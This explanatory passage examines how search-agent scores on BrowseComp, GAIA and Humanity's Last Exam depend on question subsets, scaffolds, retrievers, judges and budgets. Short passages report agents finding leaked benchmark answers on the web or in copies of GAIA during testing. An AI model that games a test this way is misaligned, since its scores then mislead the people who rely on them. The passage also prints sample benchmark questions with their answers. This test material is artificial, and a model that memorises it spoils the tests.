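# How search agents are tested on BrowseComp, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, and what testing on subsets does to their scores

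## What does a score on one of these benchmarks consist of?

A search agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that repeatedly calls tools such as web search and code execution and reads the results until it gives an answer. OpenAI and Google offer agents under the name Deep Research, and university groups and other companies build many more. Developers mostly compare them on three sets of short-answer questions. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers take a long search to find but are easy to check. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions that people find simple but tedious, and that can require browsing, arithmetic or reading an attached file. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions from academic experts in over a hundred subjects.

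Developers usually publish an agent's result on each benchmark as a single percentage. Many compute it on only some of the questions, and it is hard to judge how this affects the score without knowing what else the score depends on.

### The agent loop

Chen, Faria and colleagues write in *DR Tulu 2* that the agent sends queries to a search engine, receives results, and repeats this until it arrives at an answer, often after hundreds of searches in a single attempt.

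Li (2026), in *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, gave an agent a much easier question that belongs to no benchmark: which chief executive of the four largest US banks, as of early 2024, had held the post longest? The model planned to identify the banks first. It wrote a short program that queried the search engine and opened pages. Only what the program printed entered the model's context, the text the model works from at each step. The model took notes from that output, wrote the next query, and after four tool calls compared four starting dates and answered Jamie Dimon. The attempt took 56 seconds. When Li ran the same question again with the same settings, the agent made eleven tool calls and reached the same answer.

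An attempt at a benchmark question can take many rounds of searching. *Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report* (Cai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) includes the trace of one attempt at a BrowseComp question about a doctoral thesis. The agent investigated one candidate author in its first round and another in its second. In the twelfth, it was still rewording its searches to confirm a line in the acknowledgments.

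Attempts this long can overflow the context, so the scaffold has to select what to keep. The scaffold is the program around the model that sets its prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rule.

### One percentage taken apart

Cai and colleagues at Tencent, Tsinghua University and Fudan University built a scaffold called Yunque DeepResearch around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They document their scores better than most, in enough detail to show what each one consists of.

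| | BrowseComp | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 62.5% | 78.6% | 51.7% |
| Questions | 1,266 | 103, text-only | 2,158, text-only |
| Correct answers, worked back from the score | 791 | 81 | 1,115 or 1,116 |
| Attempts per question | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limit per question | 75 tool calls, 1.5 hours | 75 tool calls, 1.5 hours | 75 tool calls, 1.5 hours |
| Model that marked the answers | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B | GPT-4o |

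Converting percentages back into counts can show how small a difference is. When Cai and colleagues removed the memory module from their scaffold, the GAIA score fell from 78.6% to 77.7%, a drop from 81 correct answers to 80.

In Cai and colleagues' comparison with rival systems, a scaffold called MiroFlow has the best GAIA score, 82.4%. They copied this score from an official report. A single run on 103 questions cannot produce it, because 84 correct answers give 81.6% and 85 give 82.5%. But 136 correct answers out of 165 do give 82.4%, and 165 is the size of GAIA's full validation set (the part with public answers), as used in *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026). So the agents in first and second place very probably answered different lists of questions, and the longer list has 62 extra questions that come with images, audio or documents.

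Readers may not be able to tell from a benchmark's name which questions a tester used. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists an evaluation named HLE-Diamond in its current index and the original Humanity's Last Exam among its legacy evaluations.

### Several attempts at one question

An agent can answer a question correctly in one run and miss it in another, because the model picks its words partly at random and web results change from hour to hour. Some developers therefore run each question several times and must choose how to combine the attempts.

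If an agent attempts one question three times and gets it right twice, its avg@3, the accuracy averaged over the three attempts, is 66.7%. Its pass@3 is 100%, because pass@3 gives full credit if at least one attempt is correct. A majority vote submits the answer that most attempts agree on, which here is the correct one, so it also scores 100%. A single attempt would have scored either 100% or 0%. Most papers call this single-attempt score, averaged over all the questions, pass@1.

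The choice matters more over a whole benchmark than the toy case suggests. Suppose an agent has a chance p = 2/3 of answering each question correctly, independently at every attempt:

- Avg@3 will come out near p, or 66.7%.
- A majority vote is safe when two or three attempts are correct, which happens with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 20/27, or 74.1%.
- Pass@3 fails only if all three attempts fail, so it comes out near 1 − (1 − p)³ = 26/27, or 96.3%.

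All three numbers describe the same agent. Pass@3 is the hardest to translate into practical use, because someone who already knows the answer has to pick out the correct attempt. A majority vote can be taken without knowing the answer, but it is part of the scaffold and triples the cost of running the agent. Avg@3 makes the score steadier without raising its expected value.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) complain in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that single runs remain the norm, and that studies which average over three attempts tend to leave out any measure of uncertainty. In their tests on GAIA, they ran most agents 64 times on every question. Few developers could do this with an agent that searches for an hour.

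### Tools, scaffold and budget

A score measures a model together with its tools and scaffold. R&D World (2026) collected figures from Anthropic's system cards, which the company publishes with each model. Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.5% with them. On BrowseComp, it scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents. The older Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.7% with them, so the newer model is 2.2 points ahead without tools but 0.2 points behind with them.

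The comparison by Liu and colleagues is more useful for measuring the effect of the scaffold alone, because they held nearly everything else fixed: the model (Alibaba's Qwen3-32B), the search engine, the 103 text-only GAIA questions and the marking. A plain loop with room for about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of context scored 33.0%. The same loop with 109,000 tokens scored 39.8%. Their own scaffold, which splits the task into sub-tasks and adds new ones as evidence arrives, scored 55.3%. That last figure calls for some caution, because developers have a strong incentive to tune their own design harder than its rivals. This concern doesn't apply to the rise from 33.0% to 39.8%, which comes from context length alone, but that rise amounts to only seven questions.

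Small faults in a scaffold also lower scores. Li says scaffold configuration is a common reason why outside testers get lower scores than Anthropic publishes. Anthropic has an interest in that explanation, but there are concrete ways it can happen. When the context fills up, a separate call to the model summarises the work so far. If the summary leaves out the original question, the agent often asks the user to repeat it, and the attempt scores zero. Search services also limit how many requests they accept. An agent that exceeds the limit gets an error message inside its search results, but the test program records no error, so a low score is the only outward sign of the problem.

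A score also depends on the budget for each question. Cai and colleagues stopped an attempt after 75 tool calls or an hour and a half. Li's configuration for BrowseComp allows 3 million tokens per question. Mustahsan and colleagues cut off each query after 120 seconds and counted every timeout as a wrong answer, because a user would experience it as one. In the attempts that *Lost in the Maze* (2025) analyses, existing scaffolds failed on more than half of the BrowseComp questions they tried, mostly because they filled their context, used up their tool budget or stopped too early. An agent that fails in one of these ways might have found the answer with a larger context or budget.

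Researchers disagree about whether a fair comparison needs equal compute budgets. Liu and colleagues set no common cap. They argue that most of their runs stop on their own, and that a cap would cut off the rest mid-task, so the test would measure which scaffolds finish in time. One objection is that without a cap, developers can raise their scores by using more computation. Liu and colleagues address this by reporting token use. On GAIA, their scaffold used 0.66 million tokens per question, against 0.48 million for Flash-Searcher, a rival that scored 44.7%.

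### Marking the answers

All three benchmarks require short answers so that they can be marked without a human, either by exact match or by a judge. In exact match, a fixed program normalises the agent's answer, for example by ignoring differences in formatting, and compares it with the reference answer. A judge is a language model that receives the question and both answers and checks whether the answers match.

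Mialon and colleagues designed GAIA for exact match. Their prompt instructs the agent to finish with a number, a few words or a comma-separated list, and to leave out units unless the question asks for them. One of their sample questions asks for the enrolment of a clinical trial, and the reference answer is 90. If an agent finds the right page and replies "90 participants", a program that accepts only a bare number marks the answer wrong, while a judge marks it right. Testers disagree about whether the score should reflect a formatting error when the agent searched well. An agent that follows the formatting rules can also be marked wrong. Another GAIA sample question requires commas as thousands separators, but the printed reference answer is "White; 5876", so an agent that writes "5,876" is marked right only if normalisation removes the comma before the answers are compared.

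Humanity's Last Exam has used a judge from the start. Phan and colleagues chose OpenAI's o3-mini, partly so that a fraction would match its decimal equivalent. Later testers have picked their own judges. For BrowseComp, Cai and colleagues used GPT-4o, while *BrowseMaster* (2025) reports scores from xVerify-9B. Li advises testers to use the same judge for all the models they compare, and to show it only the final answer, because the surrounding notes make it accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones.

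Liu and colleagues replaced GAIA's exact match with a judge and compared its verdicts with the majority verdict of three human annotators. Its verdicts matched the majority on 49 of 50 GAIA answers, and on 146 of 150 answers across three benchmarks. This is reassuring, but 50 answers are too few to rule out a disagreement rate of several percent, and many published gaps between agents are no larger than that.

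### Four kinds of subset, and two things to estimate

Teams leave questions out mainly to save money. Li puts the cost of a full run of a 900-question search benchmark at a few hundred dollars, which is manageable once but much less so for a team that wants to test every change to its scaffold. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) cites the expense for academic laboratories as the reason for using 120 BrowseComp questions, half for development and half for validation.

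Developers cut the list in four ways:

- A text-only subset keeps the questions that an agent can answer without images, audio, video or, in some versions, attached files; Phan and colleagues used one for models that cannot read images.
- A random sample gives every question the same chance of selection, as with the 200 BrowseComp questions in *BrowseMaster*, where limits on the search service ruled out a full run.
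- A calibrated subset is a fixed list that somebody chose because earlier systems scored about the same on it as on the full set.
- A cleaned version drops or repairs questions that reviewers found to be faulty, or whose answers had leaked.

Such a score could estimate either of two things, and which one is meant often goes unstated. The first is the score the same agent would get on the full set. Anyone with enough money can measure this for BrowseComp by running all 1,266 questions, though luck on individual attempts will still affect the result. The second is the agent's general ability on questions of this kind, of which the benchmark is only a sample. Mustahsan and colleagues base their statistics on this second interpretation. Under it, even a full run leaves some uncertainty, because the same writers could have produced another 1,266 questions, and the agent would have scored a little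 differently on those.

Cai and colleagues obtained 81 correct answers out of 103 on GAIA. This result is incomplete as an estimate of the score on the full validation set because it leaves out the 62 questions with files, and repeating the test on the same 103 questions would not fix that. It can also be used to estimate ability on text-only questions in general, since the questions are the right kind, but 103 is a small sample.

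Reading a score more widely, as an estimate of how an agent would do on "questions of this kind", requires saying which questions those are. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues rejected questions that the language models of the time could answer; of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. BrowseComp's questions were likewise checked to make sure that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research failed on them. "Questions of this kind" are therefore questions that particular models could not answer at a particular time, and people who use search agents mostly ask other things.

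## What does BrowseComp measure?

BrowseComp's question writers worked backwards from the answers. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* describes how a writer picked a person, place or thing, chose several properties that together singled it out, and asked which thing has them all. Working in this order makes an answer hard to find but easy to check.

One published question asks for a short-lived television series from the 1990s. One of its actors was born in Tennessee, another immigrated from the Caribbean, and the father of a third worked in law enforcement for more than thirty years. Someone who already knows the series can find these details by reading the cast's biographies, but an agent has to identify the series from the details, and none of them names anyone. Typing the whole question into a search engine probably won't help, because a single page is unlikely to describe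 all three actors' backgrounds.

Suppose the agent had a list of 1,000 short-lived series from that decade, with eight main actors each. Checking them all would mean reading up to 8,000 biographies, and the father's career might appear only in an old interview. A better plan is to list actors from Tennessee, keep those who worked on a series that ended quickly, and look for a Caribbean immigrant in the same cast. The agent then needs to research fathers only for the few series that remain, and it can confirm the right one with three biographies.

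### How hard the questions had to be

InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* reports that the question writers checked that the models of the time failed, and also ran five Google searches for each question to confirm that the answer did not appear on the first page of results.

Accounts differ on how strictly BrowseComp's question writers checked that people would find the questions hard. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, they made sure that another person could not answer within ten minutes. According to InfoQ, they only aimed for questions that would take most people longer than that. Ten minutes is short compared with the hour and a half that some testers now give an agent.

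### Does only one answer fit?

The writer of the television question knew that one series fitted the clues but could not easily rule out others, because that would have required the same long search that the question was designed to require.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of the 1,000 series had an actor from Tennessee, 5% had a Caribbean immigrant and 2% had an actor with a father in law enforcement. If these properties are independent, the expected number of other series that fit by chance is 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1, so roughly one such question in ten would have a second correct answer. If each property were twice as common, the expected number would be 0.8, and more than half of such questions would have a second correct answer. Adding a clue that fits one series in ten would then reduce the expected number to 0.08.

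A few extra clues therefore make a second correct answer much less likely. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* reports that OpenAI encouraged question writers to add such clues and to choose topics they knew well. A second answer is still possible, and an agent that finds one gets no credit because the judge sees only the reference answer.

Chen, Ma and colleagues checked about a thousand BrowseComp questions for *BrowseComp-Plus* and removed 13 because they had ambiguous or multiple answers. The real number of such questions could be higher, because the annotators were looking for evidence that supported the reference answer and had no reason to look for other valid answers.

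### Separating the model from the search engine

An agent can miss a BrowseComp question because it reasons badly or because the search engine never returns the page it needs. These causes are hard to tell apart on the live web, where pages appear and disappear and search companies don't disclose how they rank results. Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus in 2025 to separate them. It uses 830 of the original questions and replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents.

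To build the collection, OpenAI's o3 was given each question with its answer and asked to find web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen university students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages. They marked the passage that justified each clue and confirmed that a person could answer the whole question from the documents. One question asks for a publication about culinary traditions whose three authors include an assistant professor in West Bengal. Its evidence includes the publication's abstract and the professor's staff page. On average, a question has 6.1 evidence documents, of which 2.9 contain the answer.

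The collection also needed documents that could mislead an agent. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, sent these to Google, and added the pages that came back. This gave each question about 76 distracting documents.

They could then keep the model fixed and change only the retriever, the program that returns a ranked list of documents for a query. The weak retriever was BM25, a classic method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The strong one was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and ranks documents by how close their numbers are to the query's. It can match a query to a document that expresses the same idea in different words. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of each of the five top-ranked documents.

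| Model | No search | Weak retriever | Strong retriever | Searches per question, weak / strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 / 21.7 |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 / 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% | 19.5 / 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 14.3% | 36.8% | 10.0 / 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 / 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 / 8.7 |
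| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 15.5% | 33.0% | 10.6 / 9.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 / 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 / 0.9 |

The strong retriever raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points and more than doubled the accuracy of both Claude models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most models also made one or two fewer searches per question.

The retriever can change which model scores higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 4.7 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with the weak retriever but 8.1 points behind with the strong one. This makes published comparisons on the live web harder to interpret, because two laboratories may use different search engines and report only the name of the model.

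Other changes to the search tool also helped. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 47.1% when a second model re-sorted the top 20 results before GPT-4.1 received them. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 reached 43.6% when it could open whole documents instead of getting only their first 512 tokens. Changes to the search tool alone therefore raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 14.6% to 47.1% on the same questions.

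The model matters at least as much as the retriever. With the same strong retriever, accuracy ranged from 10.4% for Qwen3-32B to 70.1% for GPT-5. Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search per question, despite instructions in its prompt to use the search tool.

### Search or reasoning?

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question instead of having it search, and it answered 93.5% correctly. Most of its failures in the other tests therefore came from not having the right documents, and the reasoning was usually easy once it had them.

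BrowseComp tests reasoning that a model can skip when it is given the evidence documents. These documents all relate to the correct answer, so the model doesn't have to decide which clue to search for first, notice that a promising candidate fails one condition, or give up on a line of search. Those steps are nearly all of the work in the television series question. A high score with the documents was also likely because the annotators had kept only questions that the documents could answer.

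Reasoning and searching were closely linked in tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which have adjustable reasoning effort. With the strong retriever, gpt-oss-120B made 2.2 searches per question at low effort and scored 24.9%. At high effort it made 18.4 searches per question and scored 42.9%. Because the model both reasoned longer and searched more, the test can't show which change raised the score.

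Better retrieval can replace some of that effort. With the weak retriever and medium effort, the same model scored 23.7% using 9.7 searches per question. It scored slightly higher at low effort with the strong retriever, using less than a quarter as many searches.

But a single good search is rarely enough. When Chen and colleagues used the whole question as one query, the top five results contained only 14.5% of the evidence documents with the strong retriever and 1.2% with the weak one. The agent has to break the question up and use what it learns from one search to write the next.

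Models can answer some BrowseComp questions without searching. GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions from memory and o3 answered 19.5%, while no other model in the table got above 7.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that these two models may have trained on BrowseComp. They may instead know more obscure facts. Either way, part of their score with search reflects memory rather than search ability.

The fixed collection may favour pages that o3 finds easily, because o3 proposed the first evidence pages. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The collection is also far smaller than the web. When they expanded it to 9.8 million documents, Qwen3-32B's accuracy with the strong retriever fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. GPT-5 scored 59.9% using Google Search, ten points less than with the strong retriever on the fixed collection. BrowseComp-Plus and BrowseComp scores therefore aren't directly comparable.

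### From 2% to 92% in under two years

Scores on the original BrowseComp have risen quickly. The table below draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, figures from R&D World, and two sites that collect published results (LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* and Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*). The earliest figure comes from Wells's *What Is BrowseComp?* (2026).

| Date | Agent | Score | Source |
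|---|---|---|---|
| Early result, 2025 | A model with browsing tools alone | 1.9% | Wells |
| Listed in November 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% | Wizwand |
| Listed in November 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 68.9% | Wizwand |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | R&D World |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, single agent | 88.0% | R&D World |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | OpenAI |
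| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 92.1% | LLM Reference |
| November 2026 | LongCat-2.5 | 91.9% | LLM Reference |

Better models account for much of this rise, but developers also changed how they ran the test. Moonshot allowed Kimi K3.1 Pro up to 500 steps per question and compressed its context whenever the context reached 200,000 tokens. Meituan allowed LongCat-2.5 up to 1,024 rounds and added a module to verify answers. OpenAI reports the highest score a model reached at any effort setting, which tends to raise every model's reported score slightly.

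Claude Opus 4.8, like Claude Mythos 5, scored higher as a team than alone. R&D World lists Opus 4.8 at 84.3% alone and 88.5% as a team, and the team score is slightly above what the newer Mythos 5 scored alone. Managing the context seems to matter less for a model that can hold a lot of text. LLM Reference lists Kimi K3 at 91.2% with context compression and 90.4% without it, when the model had room for a million tokens.

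Leaked answers may also have raised recent scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) notes that BrowseComp answers have appeared in papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where an agent can find them during the test.

### What a score above 90% is still good for

BrowseComp no longer separates the best models well. GPT-6 Astra is 0.7 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, or about nine questions out of 1,266. Two reports on nearly the same system can differ by almost as much. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, and R&D World treats their BrowseComp scores as effectively equal, at 88.0%, while OpenAI lists Fable 5 at 87.4%.

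An agent that scores 91.5% misses about 108 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. Even a perfect searcher would probably miss some of these, because the reference answer is wrong or a second answer fits. But the high scores show that most of BrowseComp is answerable. BrowseComp-Plus leaves out 436 of the original questions, mostly because o3 or the annotators could not assemble complete evidence. Even if GPT-6 Astra, which scored 91.5%, answered all of the other 830 correctly, it matched the reference answer on about 328 of the 436.

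The benchmark still distinguishes between models below the top scores. The 41 models that LLM Reference tracks score from 9.3% to 92.1%. Within one family, Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B scores 67.6% and the larger Ornith-1.5-397B scores 86.6%, a gap of about 240 questions. A high published score also gives outside testers a point of comparison, since a much lower score in their own setup may indicate the scaffold faults that Li describes.

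For Anthropic's newest models, *Claude Fable 5.2* leaves out BrowseComp and reports a different search benchmark, WANDR, in its headline table. Fable 5.2 scores 82.1% on WANDR and Fable 5.1 scores 68.7%. This 13.4-point difference is larger than any BrowseComp could still show between two models that both score above 90%.

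## What does GAIA measure?

BrowseComp questions are hard for people as well as agents, but for GAIA, Mialon and colleagues looked for questions that a patient person could answer and AI systems of 2023 mostly could not. Models already did well on professional exams in subjects such as law, yet they often made mistakes when carrying out a simple plan. GAIA questions therefore require several steps, often with different tools. Each has one short answer that a program can check.

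Small errors add up over several steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will complete 77% of five-step tasks, 60% of ten-step tasks and 36% of twenty-step tasks. At 99% per step, these figures rise to 95%, 90% and 82%. Real agents can notice a mistake and go back, so their success should fall more slowly, but a model that knows every fact it needs can still do badly on long tasks.

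### From a photograph to 5,876 minutes

One of GAIA's hardest sample questions starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one much smaller than the other. It asks which member of the smaller astronaut's NASA group had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, leaving out anyone who never flew, and for how many minutes. An agent could answer it like this:

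1. Search: open the picture for that date. NASA's *Apollo 12* (2006) shows Alan Bean on the Moon, in a photograph by Charles "Pete" Conrad.
2. Reading an image, and reasoning: identify the smaller astronaut. He is Conrad, whose reflection appears in Bean's helmet.
3. Search: find Conrad's astronaut group. He belonged to Group 2, nine men whom NASA selected in 1962.
4. Search: look up how long each of the nine spent in space. Ed White's total is 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes.
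5. Reasoning: exclude Elliot See, who died before he could fly, and compare the other eight. White has the shortest time.
6. Calculation: convert White's time to minutes. 4 × 1,440 + 60 + 56 = 5,876.

The agent needs about eleven pages: the picture, a list of the group and nine biographies. The next page to look for is always clear, because the question gives the date of the picture and each result gives the next name. The agent can still get the answer wrong by failing to exclude See, or by copying the length of White's spacewalk, 36 minutes, from his biography.

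An agent that reads only text could also work out who looks smaller, because NASA's caption mentions Conrad's reflection in the helmet.

### Three levels, and answers that are public or hidden

Paid annotators wrote most of the questions, following examples from Mialon and colleagues. The annotators also recorded the steps they took to answer them, the tools they used and the time they needed. Mialon and colleagues sorted the questions into three levels based on the steps and tools. They published the answers for the validation set and withheld the answers for the remaining questions, which form the test set.

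| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Up to 5 | About 5 to 10 | Any number | |
| Tools | None or one | Several | Any number | |
| Average time for a person | 6.8 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 17.7 minutes | |
| Validation questions | 53 | 86 | 26 | 165 |
| Test questions | 93 | 159 | 49 | 301 |

GAIA's levels only loosely match the number of steps a question takes. The question about the enrolment of a clinical trial is in Level 1, but the annotator recorded eight steps. Most were small actions such as clicking the top result, opening a menu and checking a date. Only two were searches, so the number of steps is a poor measure of how much searching a question needs.

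Level 3 scores on the validation set are also based on very few questions. Princeton HAL's *GAIA Benchmark*, a leaderboard for which a university team runs the agents itself, lists Claude Opus 4 at 42.3% on Level 3 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 57.7%. That 15-point gap is a difference of four questions. Across all 165 validation questions, Opus 4 answered one more correctly than 3.7 Sonnet.

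### How much of GAIA is web search?

Mialon and colleagues grouped the annotators' tools into broad capabilities and counted how many questions needed each one. Many questions need more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Capability | Questions | Share of 466 | Examples of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 355 | 76% | Search engine, YouTube |
| Coding | 154 | 33% | Python, calculator |
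| Images, audio and video | 138 | 30% | Image recognition, speech-to-text |
| Reading various file types | 129 | 28% | PDF viewer, Excel |
| Only what a model can do without tools | 32 | 7% | Spell checker, translator |

About a quarter of the questions, 111, need no browsing. In one, the agent gets a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales and has to total the food sales, excluding drinks. GPT-4 solved it with a short program that summed five columns. Other questions are puzzles. GPT-4 gave the wrong answer to one that describes which pieces of a broken Rubik's cube someone has found and asks for the colours of the missing piece.

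Many of the 355 questions that need browsing also need something else. Since 154 questions need coding, browsing alone can be enough for at most 312, or 67% of all GAIA questions. The true number is probably lower because other questions need images or files.

Most GAIA questions that need images, audio or video don't have them attached. Mialon and colleagues count 138 questions that need such material, but only 34 of the 109 attached files are images, recordings or videos. For the other questions, the agent has to find the material online, as in the NASA question, or inside a document. A subset that drops only the questions with attachments would therefore still contain questions about images.

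These counts describe how the annotators worked, and an agent may answer the questions differently. GPT-4 without any tools answered some of the browsing questions, mostly because it remembered facts that the annotators had looked up. GAIA marks only the final answer, so an answer from memory earns the same credit as one from a search.

### What a high score says about searching

GAIA questions usually give the agent a starting point. One asks which city certain Vietnamese specimens ended up in, and names the scientist who described them and the 2010 paper that lists them. GPT-4 with a browser searched for these details once and found "St. Petersburg" in the title of a result, even though annotators were told to avoid questions whose answers appear online in plain text.

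*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) includes another question, from Level 1, about how many thousand hours Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record marathon pace. The agent has to look up the pace and the Moon's closest distance, then divide one by the other and round the result. The question specifies which page to use for the distance.

BrowseComp questions give no such starting point. *FALCA* (2026), a paper on training search agents, instead describes GAIA as a test of whether an agent can choose the right operations and organise them into a plan.

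A high GAIA score is still evidence that an agent can search. If an agent scored 93% on a set in which 76% of the questions need browsing, it would have answered about 91% of those questions correctly even if all its mistakes fell on them. It must therefore be reliable at finding pages when it knows what to look for. The score doesn't show whether it can search for an hour without a name to start from, or recognise that a promising candidate is wrong and drop it. Level 3 probably comes closest to testing these abilities, but it makes up only 16% of GAIA.

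A low score is harder to interpret, because an agent that searches well but can't open spreadsheets or listen to recordings will still lose many points.

### From 15% to 93%

In 2023, people scored 92% on GAIA, while GPT-4 scored 15% with plugins that let it browse, read files or run code. The table also includes the top-scoring entry on the official leaderboard, Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard*. That entry covers only the test set, while the other rows cover all of GAIA.

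| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First page of a web search, 2023 | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4 without tools, 2023 | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 15% |
| People, 2023 | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 92% |
| CustomGPT.ai Research Lab v22, June 2026 | 97.9% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 93.4% |

For the first row, Mialon and colleagues typed each question into a search engine and checked whether the first page of results gave the answer, which it almost never did. GPT-4's 15% was somewhat inflated because they chose the plugins by hand for each question.

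The human score of 92% is also inflated. Mialon and colleagues had two new annotators answer each of 623 draft questions, and 68% of the drafts passed without changes. A question passed only if at least one of the two annotators agreed with its writer. The human score is the share of correct answers on the questions that passed, so it leaves out every question that both annotators got wrong. The annotators were also university graduates, so they don't represent the average person well.

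The top entry now matches these people on Levels 2 and 3 and beats them on Level 1. It lists four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the "v22" in its name suggests that its developers went through many versions. Repeated submissions can raise a score on a fixed test even when the answers are secret, because a team can use each result to decide which changes to keep.

The test questions are public, so a team could also work out the secret answers itself. At the annotators' average speeds, one person could answer all 301 questions in about 53 hours.

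Still, the rise is too large to explain by tuning alone. In September 2025, Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* described GAIA's easiest levels as too easy and its hardest questions as nearly solved. It introduced a successor, Gaia2, in which agents must act as well as find and process information, which is all GAIA requires. For example, they send messages and change calendar entries on a simulated phone, while some tools fail and new events arrive. The best models were already close to solving Gaia2's search tasks but struggled with ambiguous requests and deadlines.

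### Why the validation leaderboard closed

Hugging Face once ran a leaderboard for each set of questions. It closed the one for the validation set, saying only that it was "no longer informative". This is probably because the answers are public. A developer can adjust an agent until it gets these questions right, a model may have seen the answers in training, and an agent may find them during the test. Hugging Face asks people not to repost the questions or train on them, but copies have spread. For example, a user added a file of GAIA validation questions to a public copy of *Final_Assignment_Template*, Hugging Face's template for a course on building agents.

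Some of the public answers may also be wrong, and users have disputed them in at least five discussions on Hugging Face. An agent that has seen a wrong reference answer can get credit for repeating it, while an agent that does the research properly loses the point.

Many research papers report scores on the validation set. *ReThinker* (2026) uses only the 103 text-only questions in that set. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on improving agents' prompts, uses the validation set because the test answers aren't public. Without those answers, teams can't mark the test set themselves or study their agents' mistakes on it. They also need permission to submit to the official leaderboard. In *Request Submission Permission*, lliangchen asked for access after getting a message that the account was "not authorized to submit on GAIA".

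Validation scores from papers therefore shouldn't be ranked alongside test scores from the leaderboard. *Long Term Memory* (2024) reported both for an agent called Omne, which scored 46.1% on validation and 40.5% on test. The difference in the two sets' mix of levels explains almost none of a gap this large. GPT-4 with plugins did far better on Level 1 than on Level 2, yet weighting its level scores by each set's mix gives 14.8% on validation and 14.5% on test. The rest of Omne's gap could come from leaked answers or tuning, but it could also be luck, since the validation set has only 165 questions.

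Comparisons within one paper are safer. If two scaffolds use the same model on the same validation questions, both benefit from the same memorized answers, so the difference between their scores is more trustworthy than either score. This no longer holds if one scaffold searches more widely and so finds more leaked answers, or if the developers tuned only one of them on the validation set.

Public answers also let outsiders repeat a validation run and check each answer. Princeton HAL lets readers download a record of every run and see whether an agent found an answer in a source or in a copy of the benchmark. On the official leaderboard, teams don't have to submit the agent's reasoning, and only Hugging Face can check which answers are right.

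## What does Humanity's Last Exam measure when the agent can search?

Persistent searching helps much less with Humanity's Last Exam than with GAIA, because most of the exam's questions require knowledge that few people outside one academic field have. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released the exam in January 2025 to test models without tools. Within weeks, OpenAI was also using it to show what a search agent could do.

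Search helps much more with some questions than with others. One of the sample questions that Phan and colleagues published asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. An agent could look for an anatomical study that gives the number. Another asks which syllables in a verse of the Psalms are closed, according to recent research on how medieval readers pronounced Biblical Hebrew. The agent could find that research but would still have to apply it to every word.

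### A question with almost nothing to look up

A third sample question, from computer science, is about graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges. A marker lies along one edge, with its two ends labelled 0 and 1. At each step, a coin flip decides which end stays, and the other end moves to a random neighbour of the point where the first end stayed. For which class of graphs will the marker, in the long run, be equally likely to be in every possible position? There are five options, and the right one follows from a short argument:

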